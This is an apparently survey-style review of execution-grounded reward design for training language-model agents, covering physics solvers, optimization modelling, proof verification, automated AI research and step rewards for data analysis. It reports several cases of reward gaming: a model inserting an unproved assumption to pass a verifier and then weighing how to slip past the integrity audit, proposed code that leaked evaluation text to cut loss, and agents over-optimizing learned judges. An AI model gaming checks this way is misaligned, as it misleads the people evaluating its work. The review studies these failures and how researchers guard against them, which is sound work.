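Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write such solvers for eight families of equations, from simple transport to the flow of an incompressible fluid. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The untrained models almost never wrote an accurate solver, so the researchers first had them imitate 2,048 examples of working ones. Training with GRPO followed, in groups of eight. The method, RLVP, uses this reward:

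R = V × exp(−E / 0.05) × exp(−D / 2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. E is the solution's error relative to the size of a hidden reference solution. D is the difference between how much the program's solution violates the equation and how much the reference does, as a fraction of the reference's violation. Even the reference violates the equation slightly, because it exists only on a grid.

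An error of 1% multiplies the reward by 0.82, an error of 5% by 0.37, and an error of 20% by 0.02. A solver that returns only zeros has an error of 100% and earns at most two billionths of a point, even though a simulation in which nothing moves can pass conservation checks.

Cai and colleagues also interpret the accuracy term as the probability of passing a pass-or-fail test whose tolerance is drawn at random each time. If the tolerance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%, a program with error E passes with probability exp(−E / 0.05). The graded reward is therefore the average result of many such tests, some strict and some lenient.

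Each further halving of the error adds less to the accuracy term. Halving an error of 5% adds 0.24, while halving an error of 0.1% adds only 0.01. GRPO can make up for such small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four solvers in a group earn 0.98 and four earn 0.99, their advantages are still −1 and +1.

The researchers then tested the models on 143 new cases from the same eight families, counting a solver as successful if its error was at most 1%.

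| Model | Programs that ran validly | Success on one attempt | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, trained | 69% | 63% | 84% |
| 7B, trained | 80% | 68% | 83% |
| 14B, trained | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained on this task | 81% | 24% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, wrote programs that ran about as often as those of the trained 7B model, but far fewer of them were accurate. 81% of Claude's programs ran and 24% were accurate, a gap that shows how common silent errors are in this kind of code. The gap might be smaller with a looser accuracy limit, since the median error of Claude's best attempts was 1.15%, just outside the cut-off. The trained models had also learned from solvers for the same equations, while Claude received a plain request and had no chance to debug its code.

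In a separate experiment with the 7B model, 58% of single attempts succeeded when V was the whole reward, compared with 71% when the reward also included accuracy. Rewarding only whether the program ran worked better here than the calculation with 100 hypothetical rollouts would suggest, probably because the model had already been trained to imitate good solvers, so a program that ran was often right.

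On ten kinds of equation that the model had never seen, training with the reward for running produced success within eight attempts in 21% of cases, down from 28% before any reinforcement learning. Adding the accuracy term raised this to 33%, and the run with the full reward, including D, reached 57%. D made almost no difference on the familiar equations, so it may help a model generalize, though the difference between separate training runs could be due to chance.

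Cai and colleagues argue that the model learned reusable pieces of numerical method and recombined them. Their best example is an equation that combines transport, diffusion and a reaction, where success within eight attempts rose from 0% after imitation to 100% after reinforcement learning. The transfer is real but uneven, since the model still struggled with transport and diffusion without the reaction, which should be easier if it were recombining pieces.

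Every training problem also needed a reference solution. The method trains a model to write solvers for equations that people can already solve, on simple domains such as lines and squares. The oracle problem would return for a new equation with no trusted solver.

### Optimization problems with a known best value

A solver is software that finds the best choice under given constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a company. The hard part is turning a description in words into the variables, constraints and goal that the solver needs. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this. Their method is named OMSO in the current version of the paper and EVOM in an earlier one.

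One of their examples concerns a golf course that must carry at least 80 guests in as few carts as possible. A golf cart holds four guests, a pull cart holds one, and golf carts can make up at most 60% of the total. The right answer is 29 carts. The model writes code that states the problem, the solver runs it, and the reward is:

R = format score + 1 if the solver's best value matches the known answer

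The format score is worth up to 1 point for putting the reasoning and code in the right places. The model learned the format early in training, and after that only the match made a difference to the reward. Correctness kept improving slowly.

Training on outcomes raised average accuracy across five sets of test problems from 42.33% to 60.48%. A model trained to imitate worked solutions with full reasoning and code reached 59.38%. Most of the 1.1-point gap comes from one test set, IndustryOR, where the model trained on outcomes scored 31% and the imitating model scored 27%. When the researchers switched both models to a different solver without further training, the imitating model fell to 0% on a set of easy problems, while the model trained on outcomes scored 84.81%.

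With a third solver, COPT, the untrained model scored 0% on every test set, so reinforcement learning would have had little or no success to reward. Guan and colleagues first had the model imitate 100 translated programs, which raised its score on OptiBench, one of the five test sets, to 57.30%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.79%.

Matching the best value is strong evidence that a model of the problem is right, because most mistakes change the answer. A program that omits the 60% limit, for example, would return 20 carts instead of 29. But some mistakes don't affect the answer, and a program that wrongly allows negative numbers of carts still returns 29.

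The tolerance also affects which answers count as correct. If a program allows fractions of a cart, the best value is about 28.57, with 17.14 golf carts in the fleet. Training used a tolerance of 0.01% and would reject that answer, but the final evaluation accepted anything within 5% and would count it as correct.

Two graduate students checked answers to 516 of the OptiBench problems by hand. The share of fully correct answers rose from 51.55% to 63.37% with training. Errors in the variables, such as allowing a fractional number of carts, fell from 6.59% to 0.78%, but errors in the constraints fell only from 18.02% to 16.09%. The students judged the constraints correct in 59.7% of the trained model's code and 26.4% of its written reasoning. Both figures are below the share of fully correct answers, which suggests that some right answers came from flawed formulations of the problem.

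The claim that this training requires no worked solutions also needs qualifying. The training never showed the model the reference programs, but the researchers ran such programs to get the 3,000 training answers. They also had to correct several wrong reference answers in one of the test sets.

Other projects on the same kind of task reward error-free runs differently. *PEARL* (2026) requires the code to run but gives no reward for that alone. *MiniOpt* (2026) scores a wrong answer slightly higher than a crash. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), in which one model sets problems for another to solve, gives 0.1 even to code that fails, so that the second model keeps writing code. The table leaves out points for format and for the written version of the problem. In the table, w is the weight that the self-play reward puts on matching the best value.

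| Design | Right value | Runs, wrong value | Fails to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *PEARL* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *MiniOpt* | 2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| *Self-Play* | 1 | 1 − w | 0.1 |

*MiniOpt* scores a wrong answer half a point higher than a crash. How much this small gap matters depends on the rest of the group. Suppose a GRPO trainer uses these values, and a group of eight contains one right answer, four wrong ones and three crashes. The mean is −1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so the advantages are +2.6 for the right answer, −0.2 for each wrong answer and −0.6 for each crash. Training pushes towards the right answer and away from both wrong answers and crashes.

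If the group instead has four wrong answers and four crashes, the wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the crashes get −1. Dividing by the standard deviation has magnified the half-point difference between their rewards, so training reinforces the wrong answers. This may be worthwhile early on, when the model needs to learn to write code that runs. But on problems the model never solves, the reward only trains it to avoid crashes.

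### Graded against binary rewards

Partial credit can also go to a program that solves part of the problem, which is more useful than credit for running. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* contains the most direct comparison between such a reward and a binary one. A verifier breaks the correctness of a program into proof obligations, separate facts such as "this index never runs past the end of the array". The graded reward is:

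s = Ω + 2 (if everything is proved) − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof assumes what it should establish)

Ω is the weighted share of obligations that the program meets, between 0 and 1. The researchers fix the list of obligations before the agent starts, so the agent can't raise its score by adding easy ones. A complete and honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes the verifier only because the agent weakened the specification scores at most 0.

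For the comparison, the researchers trained the same 35-billion-parameter model in the same environment for the same number of steps, but gave it a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else.

| Training | Writing code and proof | Adding a proof to correct code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

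The graded reward's lead was 28 of the 124 test problems on the first task and 2 of the 129 on the second, and the second lead could easily be chance. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so all the trained scores are somewhat optimistic.

The two runs on the first task also used different helper models. Each helper specialized in proofs and had been trained with the same kind of reward as the run it assisted. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the graded run reached 88.7% without a helper, still far above the binary run with one.

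The researchers attribute this to a binary reward giving no signal when every attempt in a group fails. That is surely part of the reason, but the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks, so its average success rate doesn't explain why only one of them benefited. Perhaps the first task had more problems on which the model always failed, or the unmet obligations gave better guidance when there was code to change as well as a proof.

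Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on these problems failed the integrity audit, depending on model size. In one recorded episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model inserted an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The verifier then reported that every obligation had been met, and the submission was penalized only because of the audit. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. By the end of training, failures of this kind had fallen to nearly zero in the 35-billion-parameter model.

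### AI research as the task

All the tasks so far have a best possible result or a known answer, but research usually has only a score that someone might improve. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests ideas for improving the training of language models. One model proposes an idea in words, a second turns it into changes to an existing program, and a GPU cluster runs the modified program.

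In the first problem, the idea had to improve a GRPO program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems. The score was the highest accuracy reached on a validation set within a fixed time. In the second, the idea had to improve the training of a small model on web text. The score was 1 divided by the loss after 25 minutes, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

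The researchers first used the scores to guide a search, without training the model that proposed the ideas. In each round, they showed the model earlier ideas and their results, and asked it for variations on the successful ideas and for new ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the second problem, the search cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution takes 2.1.

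The winning idea for mathematics, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed in the second round, replaced the GRPO objective with a simpler one and used carefully tuned settings. The search picked it from hundreds of ideas by accuracy on one validation set, so some of the 21-point gain may be specific to that set. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the ideas work on other data or with larger models.

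The next experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, the model that generated the ideas. It used GRPO with group sizes of 256 or 128, and an idea whose code failed received a reward of 0. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the second problem, but the best score in each round fluctuated without improving. Even after training, the average idea scored below the original program's 0.48 on the mathematics problem and about 0.307 on the second, partly because failed ideas counted as 0.

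The model had learned to propose safe ideas. At the start of training on the second problem, 51 of its 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were. One change swaps a standard method of rescaling numbers inside the network for another, and the other averages the network's recent states. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning had failed to run more often, and the researchers suspect that this is why training discouraged long reasoning.

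The reward formula for the second problem makes the collapse unsurprising. A program that runs but changes nothing earns about 0.307, and one that fails earns 0. The best idea in the whole search, with a loss of 3.1407, would earn only 0.318. An idea that would match this record therefore has to run more than 96% of the time to earn more on average than a program that runs and changes nothing. The rise in the average reward could even come entirely from fewer crashes. If every working idea earned 0.307, increasing the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would account for it.

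The scores also depended on which model wrote the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% of the implementations ran, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. A reward of 0 may mean that the idea was bad, or that it was good but hard to program.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model earlier ideas and their results, rewarding longer responses, and penalizing ideas that resembled those of the previous round. The length reward kept the responses long but didn't raise the scores, and the similarity penalty kept the ideas varied without clearly improving them. The researchers stopped these runs early, so longer runs might have gone better.

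Part of the problem is that reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, while a scientist looking for a breakthrough cares about the best result. The search could keep one excellent idea and ignore many failures, but in training those failures lowered the average reward.

The evaluation code also needed protection. Loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a model with access to that text gets a low loss without learning anything. Early in development, several proposed changes gave the model this access by altering the part of the network that controls which text it can see. To prevent this, the researchers used a fixed evaluation function that reveals the text one piece at a time, and they locked the evaluation settings. For the mathematics problem, they put the validation code in a separate file that the system could not read or change.

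In each of these experiments, training improved exactly what was measured, whether or not that was what the researchers wanted. The researchers put much of their work into making the two match, using hidden reference solutions, audits and locked evaluation files. For the gene question, even a score based on a known answer would not show which of the agent's steps were sound.

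## Experiments that reward individual analysis steps

Ma tested whether step rewards help by training an agent that analyses gene activity several times, changing only the reward. Each run started from the same 14-billion-parameter data-analysis model, released by Qiao and colleagues. In the short tasks, the agent had to count the cells that passed two quality filters. In the longer ones, it had to count the genes that differed significantly between two groups and get a number close to that of a standard pipeline.

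### Three rewards for the same agent

Ma's simplest reward is based only on the final answer. It still depends on running code, because a program computed the reference count and the agent has to compute its own. The other two rewards add a score for each step to this one, so the experiment tests the effect of adding step scores to an execution-based reward and does not compare execution-based rewards with other kinds.

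One of them adds three general checks: whether the code ran, whether it used the real data and whether it produced output. The other adds the same three checks and the six validity rules. Each check scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward for step t is:

r_t = 0.2 × q_t (plus the final-answer reward at the last step)

Here q_t is the average of the checks in use, or 0 if the step is badly formatted. The table lists the mistakes that score 0 under each rule. A parametric test, such as a t-test, assumes the data follow a particular distribution.

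| Validity rule | Mistake that scores 0 |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Running a parametric test with no normalized data in memory |
| Raw counts | Running a parametric test when only raw counts are in memory |
| Choice of test | Using a test that doesn't suit the data, such as a parametric test on raw counts |
| Multiple tests | Running many tests and never correcting the results |
| Leakage | Fitting a transformation to all the data before splitting off the test set |
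| Claims | Giving a final answer whose numbers or names don't appear in the computed output |

The first three rules overlap heavily, so an agent that runs a t-test on raw counts can fail all three at once. An agent that doesn't correct its p-values for multiple tests fails only one rule, which Ma's system applies at the end of the rollout. If all nine checks count towards the average, that failure lowers the reward by 0.2 / 9, or about 0.02 points. One extra step that passes every check adds 0.2 points, nine times as much.

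The prompt also reveals part of what the rules check. It specifies the type of test and the limit on false discoveries so that the question has a single right answer, but that limit strongly hints that the p-values need correcting. The agent's main remaining decision is how to prepare the data.

Ma trained with each reward three times, from different random seeds, for 60 steps of GRPO. The table shows average success on 24 separate test tasks. It also includes two rewards that use learned judges instead of the programmed checks.

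| Added to the final-answer reward | Before training | After training | Best during training | Updates kept, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 37 |
| Execution checks | 22.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 60 |
| Execution checks and validity rules | 26.4% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 60 |
| Learned judge of validity | 15.3% | 36.1% | 52.8% | 60 |
| Baseline learned judge | 29.2% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 41 |

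Ma's main conclusion is that rewarding valid method works better than rewarding execution alone. Training with rules that reward valid method finished at 33.3%, compared with 20.8% for execution checks, and finished higher with every seed. But training with a reward for the final answer alone finished higher than both and produced the largest improvement.

### How firm the ranking is

All the runs started from the same model, so the figures before training should be nearly equal, but they range from 12.5% to 29.2%. The rewards can't have caused this spread of almost 17 points, because no training had happened yet. The spread is also wider than the final gap between the rules and the execution checks, which is 12.5 points, or three of the 24 tasks.

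The ranking also changes if a different column is used. At their best during training, the execution checks reached 50.0% and the rules reached 44.4%. These peaks overstate performance because each is the best of seven evaluations. An agent with a constant true success rate of 35% would be expected to score about 48% in its best evaluation if each evaluation were an independent set of 24 attempts. The real evaluations reused the same tasks, so the inflation is probably smaller.

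Ma puts more weight on the last column, where the final-answer reward lost 23 of its 60 updates to groups with identical rewards, while the execution checks, the rules and the validity judge lost none. Ma concludes that step rewards let an agent keep learning on long tasks that it rarely solves.

This is less impressive given how the trainer calculates advantages. Suppose six identical rollouts each contain four steps worth 0.2 points each. The average total is 0.8, and subtracting it from each step's reward-to-go gives advantages of 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The trainer keeps any group with a nonzero advantage, so it keeps this one even though no rollout was better than another. These advantages reflect only the rewards already collected, so their effect averages out to zero, like the leftover from potential-based bonuses. With any reward that gives points for early steps, the trainer will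 therefore keep nearly every update, whether or not it teaches the agent anything. With execution checks, the trainer kept all 60 updates, and the agent finished slightly below where it had started.

The rules may also have had few mistakes to correct. The rate of statistical errors was 2.7% with the rules, 3.6% with the execution checks and 3.8% with the final-answer reward. The rates are in the expected order, but all three are low, and Ma measured them with the same kind of programmed check that the rules use.

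### What the learned judge added

Ma also trained a four-billion-parameter judge model to score steps in place of the written rules. It learned from 3,988 scored examples, about a third of them from biology. The judge writes a probe before giving its score. The code for running probes in batches was unfinished, so the system never ran them during training, and the judge based its scores on reading alone.

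With this judge, success rose from 15.3% to 52.8% by step 20 and then fell to 36.1% by step 60. All three seeds peaked at step 20. If peaks fell at random among seven evaluations, three runs would peak at the same step about 2% of the time, and this would happen for at least one of the five rewards about 10% of the time. So the early rise is probably real, but the matching peaks are not conclusive.

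Ma attributes the decline to over-optimization, in which the agent kept improving its step scores after they had stopped reflecting success on the task. The evidence is that average task success during training stayed flat at about 18%. This explains the decline but not the earlier rise, because average task success didn't improve before step 20 either.

An agent could easily over-optimize against the judge's scores. The judge gave sound steps about 0.95 on average and unsound ones between 0.7 and 0.8. Each score is multiplied by 0.2, so an agent gains 0.03 to 0.05 points by replacing an unsound step with a sound one, but about 0.14 points or more by adding another unsound step.

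Even weak scores can help choose among finished attempts. When the agent made eight attempts at each task, a random choice succeeded 18.2% of the time and the judge's choice 45.8%. At least one attempt was right on 66.7% of the tasks, so the judge closed more than half of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. The gain was 48 points on the short quality-filter tasks but only 3 on the longest gene comparisons, where the agent most needed help. Ma compared the judge with a random choice but not with taking the most common answer, which requires no judge.

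The baseline judge, which had seen no biology examples, failed to give a readable score on 98% of rollouts. Ma's system counts an unreadable score as 0, so this reward was almost the same as the final-answer reward. Ma rightly excludes this run as a test of general-purpose judges, but it is a useful accidental repeat of the final-answer experiment. The two runs finished close together, at 36.1% and 38.9%. Their improvements of 7 and 26 points mean little because the starting figures vary so much.

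This accident also weakens what Ma considers the strongest evidence for step rewards. On BiomniBench-DA, a set of biology analyses, a language model scored 41 of the agent's analyses against experts' criteria. The agents trained with execution checks, rules and the validity judge met 45%, 48% and 52% of the criteria, compared with 25% for the final-answer reward and 22% for the untrained agent. But the agent with the broken judge met 43%, even though its reward was nearly identical to the final-answer reward. That 18-point difference is most of the apparent benefit of step rewards. On DABench, a broader set of 249 data-analysis questions, every trained agent scored within a few points of the untrained one.

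Ma's experiment is a careful one-person course project that compares the right things. It provides some evidence that validity rules are better than execution checks alone, but no good evidence that either is better than rewarding the final answer.

### Whether good scores mean good results

A step reward is useful only if attempts with higher step scores tend to be better. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GRACE-DS* without training any model. They gave eight language models ten prediction tasks on tabular data and used programmed checks to find mistakes such as fitting a model on the validation data, leaving missing values untreated or submitting code that nobody could rerun.

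Their step reward gives 55% of the weight to predictive performance on validation data, 15% to planning and 30% to the checks on code and process. The researchers measured the rank correlation between this reward and each attempt's final performance on hidden test data, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.176, and it ranged from 0.050 to 0.239 across all the weightings they tried.

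The checks are still useful, because an agent's result is worthless if it used the test data improperly, however good the score. But with correlations this weak, a higher step reward is little evidence that an attempt will predict better. When the researchers told agents to maximize the step reward, the reward barely rose (by 0.003 and 0.014 in two versions) and performance on the hidden data fell by 0.050 and 0.039. On this performance scale, 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a strong reference model.

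Tsymbalov and colleagues also penalize serious mistakes more heavily than Ma does. An agent that leaks the target variable into the inputs or tampers with protected data gets zero reward for the whole step, even if it passes the easier checks. If Ma's reward treated a missing correction this way, the agent would lose all 0.2 points for the final step instead of about 0.02.

### Rewarding a traceable chain of evidence

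A reward can check whether each claim in the answer is based on something the agent computed, instead of checking for a list of possible mistakes. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to record these connections as it works. They form an evidence graph, a network of data and claims in which every link points from a piece of evidence to what depends on it.

The graph grows in three ways. Running code produces new variables, and the code shows which earlier variables each one came from. The *bind* command turns a variable into a claim in words, filling in the number from memory so that the agent can't type one itself. The *infer* command draws a new claim from earlier ones and records the reasoning. When the agent submits its answer, anyone can follow the links back to the original file.

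In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to decide which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 items and sells 30 a day, and deliveries take six days. The agent's code calculates that the stock will run out in four days, two days before a delivery could arrive. *Bind* turns these numbers into claims, and *infer* combines the claims with a comparison of the three warehouses to recommend A.

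The uncorrected gene analysis would fit this structure. The code computes 1,012, and *bind* produces the true claim that 1,012 genes have p-values below 0.05. The agent then wrongly infers that 1,012 genes really differ. The graph shows this inference, but a further check is needed to detect that it is wrong.

In training, that task falls to a small OpenAI model, which contributes to two of the three terms in the reward:

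R = 0.40 × (share of code steps that ran) + 0.15 × (average verdict on the inferences) + 0.35 × (score for the final answer)

The model gives each valid inference +1 and each invalid one a negative score (−0.5 in the paper's main text, −1 in its appendix). It scores the final answer from 0 to 3, which the trainer rescales to 0–1. If a question has a known answer, the model compares the final answer with it. For open-ended research questions, it judges relevance, depth and logic without a reference answer. Rollouts that never submit an answer receive a separate penalty, and the trainer caps totals at 0.8.

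Clean execution has the largest weight. A rollout with a wrong answer, clean code and valid inferences can earn 0.55 points. One with a right answer, valid inferences and an error in one of four code steps earns 0.80. A perfect rollout would earn 0.90, but the cut-off reduces it to 0.80, so a single recoverable error like the KeyError in the gene example carries no penalty.

The reward assesses individual steps and inferences but combines the results into one number for the whole rollout, so all the text the agent wrote gets the same advantage. If one inference out of five is invalid, the total falls, but training doesn't discourage that inference any more than the other four.

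Jin and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. The table compares three versions on four sets of tasks. The research reports are scored out of 5, and the grounding rate is the share of claims in the answers that a language model found supported by the recorded evidence.

| Version | DABench | DSBench | TableBench | Research reports | Overall | Grounding rate |
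|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 85.99 | 66.43 | 73.58 | 3.31 | 73.68 | 87.61 |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.10 | 62.40 | 71.85 | 3.12 | 70.42 | 85.29 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 84.05 | 65.52 | 64.62 | 2.15 | 65.35 | 76.46 |

Training on the final answer alone made the model worse overall than no reinforcement learning. But it raised the score by about 3 points on DSBench, where the agent must combine several tables to find a specific answer. About three-quarters of the overall drop came from the research reports, where a small model assigned the training reward without a reference answer.

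Jin and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because training favors long, repetitive solutions, which have more opportunities for unsupported claims. When several rollouts in a group succeed, all their text receives a positive advantage, so a long solution gets more total reinforcement than a short one. The paper gives no measurements of this effect.

The researchers removed the execution term and the judged inferences together, so the experiment can't show which of them accounts for the full reward's success. The appendix gives the purpose of each (execution for early training, inferences for the quality of the graph) but reports no run that leaves out only one. It also mentions that quick versions of these experiments used groups of four rollouts instead of eight, but doesn't specify whether the final-answer run did. If it did, the smaller group would have put that run at a disadvantage.

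A high grounding rate also doesn't guarantee a good answer. A version that imitated only single steps, not whole solutions, had the highest grounding rate (95.01%) but an overall score of 37.78.

### Finding the place where a program went wrong

Comparing a faulty program with a correct one as both run can show where the fault is. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) uses this idea to train an agent that writes short programs that must pass tests. Each problem comes with a correct reference program.

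The method sorts every attempt into one of four groups. If a program crashes, the error message gives the location of the fault. If it passes all the tests, or if its structure differs too much from the reference to compare, every part gets equal credit. The remaining programs, which were about 35% of attempts, run and look similar to the reference but fail at least one test. The system runs both the attempt and the reference on the first failed test and records the variables after each block of code. A language model then uses the two records to find the first block where the programs really diverge.

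In one example, the task is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing sequence in a list. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5 the answer is 3, but the faulty program returns 4 because it uses "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". Its variables match those of a correct program until it compares the two 3s. The method applies the whole penalty to the code containing that comparison.

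Suppose a program of 100 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model writes) has an advantage of −0.6. Ordinary GRPO spreads this evenly, at −0.006 per token. If the advantage is instead assigned only to a faulty block of five tokens, each gets −0.12 and the other 95 get zero. The total is the same, but training no longer discourages the correct code around the mistake.

The researchers trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model and tested it on two sets of short Python problems.

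| Where the penalty goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| The whole program (ordinary GRPO) | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| A random block | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| The last block that differs | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| The first block that differs | 82.1% | 68.9% |

The order makes sense, and the random block is a good control because it concentrates the penalty equally in the wrong place. But the differences are small. The lead over ordinary GRPO is about five of HumanEval's 164 problems. Comparing the programs as they ran also made training take 18% longer.

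The result depends on which model finds the fault. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, the agent scored 78.9% and 66.1%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Kumar and colleagues point out that the trained agent still beat the smaller model's own 70.7% on HumanEval, and take this as evidence that the agent wasn't simply copying a better programmer. But the agent was already ahead before training, with a score of 78.6%.

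For the gene question, the method would compare the agent's analysis with a reference analysis, find that the variables agree until the reference corrects its p-values, and penalize only the code that counted uncorrected p-values. This would be better targeted than any of the rewards above, but harder to apply, because scientists can reach the same conclusion through different analyses. If an agent normalized the data by another accepted method, its numbers would differ from the reference from that point on, and the comparison would mark a valid step as the first error. The paper's method also gives no reward to a program that breaks structural rules derived from the reference, even if it passes every test.

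### Separating a step's score from its credit

*VeriGraph* scores every step but spreads the result across the whole rollout. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, tested whether spreading the result this way matters. Their model reads a faulty program and writes a test to expose the fault. A successful test needs an input on which the program fails and the correct output for that input.

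A learned judge, trained on labels obtained by running code, scores the steps of the model's reasoning. To create the labels, the researchers stopped a solution after each step, had a model finish it eight times and ran the resulting tests. They labelled a step as good if it kept at least 90% of the previous success rate. If four of eight endings succeeded before a step and only two after it, they labelled the step as bad. They then used a second language model to filter out doubtful labels.

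With ordinary GRPO and no step scores, the seven-billion-parameter model succeeded on 25.17% of 437 test tasks. Adding the average step score to the reward gave 24.71%, no improvement. Using the lowest step score instead gave 26.77%, and giving each step an advantage based on its own score gave 27.69%. The last two results are only four tasks apart, so the clearest lesson is that averaging can waste the information in step scores, because several good steps can offset a bad one. Both Ma's average over checks and Jin and colleagues' average over inferences have this weakness.

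*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compares two runs that started from the same partly trained model, whereas the starting points in Ma's comparison were unequal. Both runs used the same reward for the whole attempt, but one also used step scores to weight the update. Accuracy was 53.0% with step scores and 48.0% without. The agent trained with step scores also needed fewer steps on average, 17.0 instead of 23.5, so the scores didn't encourage padding.

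### Where the studies disagree about outcome rewards

The final-answer reward performed best in Ma's experiment but did more harm than good in Jin and colleagues'. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports mixed results on logic puzzles. Rewarding only the answer made the model perform worse than the untrained model on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. Giving 20% of the reward's weight to the reasoning steps was enough to prevent this.

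Much of the conflict comes from using the name "outcome reward" for different rewards. Ma's compares a number with the result of a fixed program, while Jin and colleagues' is a language model's score, which did the most damage on reports that have no reference answer. Jin and colleagues' model had already learned from complete solutions that recorded their evidence, and a reward for the answer alone did not reinforce that habit. Ma tested on the same kinds of question as in training, where a narrow reward has fewer chances to do harm.

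The studies agree more on what step scores can add to a reliable outcome reward. The code-repair agent gained 5 points, the test-writing model 2.5, and Kumar and colleagues' programs 1.5 to 3. Qiu and colleagues also got better results from combining step scores with the outcome than from the outcome alone. None of these experiments judged steps only by whether the code ran without errors. Ma's run with execution checks came closest to doing so, and it ended without improvement.

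They also disagree about why outcome rewards fall short. Kumar and colleagues blame the difficulty of locating mistakes more than a shortage of successful attempts. Ma blames groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. Both can be right about their own agents, since about 45% of Kumar and colleagues' training programs were already correct, while Ma's agent succeeded on roughly 18% of its training rollouts.

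The choice of explanation affects when a trainer should use step scores. Gan and colleagues add them only to successful rollouts, so the model can't earn reward by fooling the judge on a failed one, but this doesn't help when every rollout fails. *VeriGate* (2026) instead uses step scores only when all rollouts in a group get the same outcome reward. This helps on the hardest problems, but according to the paper, the scores of learned step judges are also least reliable on those problems.

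## Judges that run their own code

A learned judge that only reads the record of an agent's work can miss mistakes that the record doesn't show. Letting the judge run code should help, but judges that run code usually differ from reading judges in other ways too. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to check each mathematics solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, running Python when needed. Choosing among 128 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 79.0% of MATH500 problems, against 72.4% for a general model of the same size reasoning in words. The two judges differed in training, procedure and tools, so this comparison can't show how much Python contributed. Measuring that requires removing the code while keeping everything else the same.

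### Showing a judge the output

The simplest such experiment varies only whether the judge sees what a program produced. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people request a program, run versions from two anonymous models and vote. About 4,700 of these votes became BigCodeReward, a test in which a judge predicts whether people preferred the first program, the second or neither. The judge sees either the code alone or the code with its output, such as logs, plots and screenshots. The table gives the percentage of votes that four of the 15 judges predicted correctly.

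| Judge | All requests, code only | All requests, with output | Scientific code only | Scientific code with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 52.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 53.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 46.6 |

Seeing the output helped 13 of the 15 judges, and the median change on scientific code was +6.3 points. The two judges that got worse are both InternVL3 models, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute such drops to poor handling of mixed text and images.

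These votes, though, show which answer people preferred, which may not be the correct one. Someone comparing two answers to the gene question might well prefer the list of 1,012 genes to an empty one. The voters had also seen the output, so part of the gain may come from giving the judge the same information as the people it was imitating.

A data-analysis agent's record normally includes the printed output, so a judge that reads the record already gets much of this benefit. It is still unclear whether running its own probes would help the judge further.

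### How DataPRM checks a step

Qiu and colleagues built a judge called DataPRM for this purpose. They began by testing three existing step judges on part of DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data-analysis questions. None did better than majority vote, which picks the most common answer. The judges missed silent errors, and they gave low scores to grounding errors even in attempts that went on to reach the right answer.

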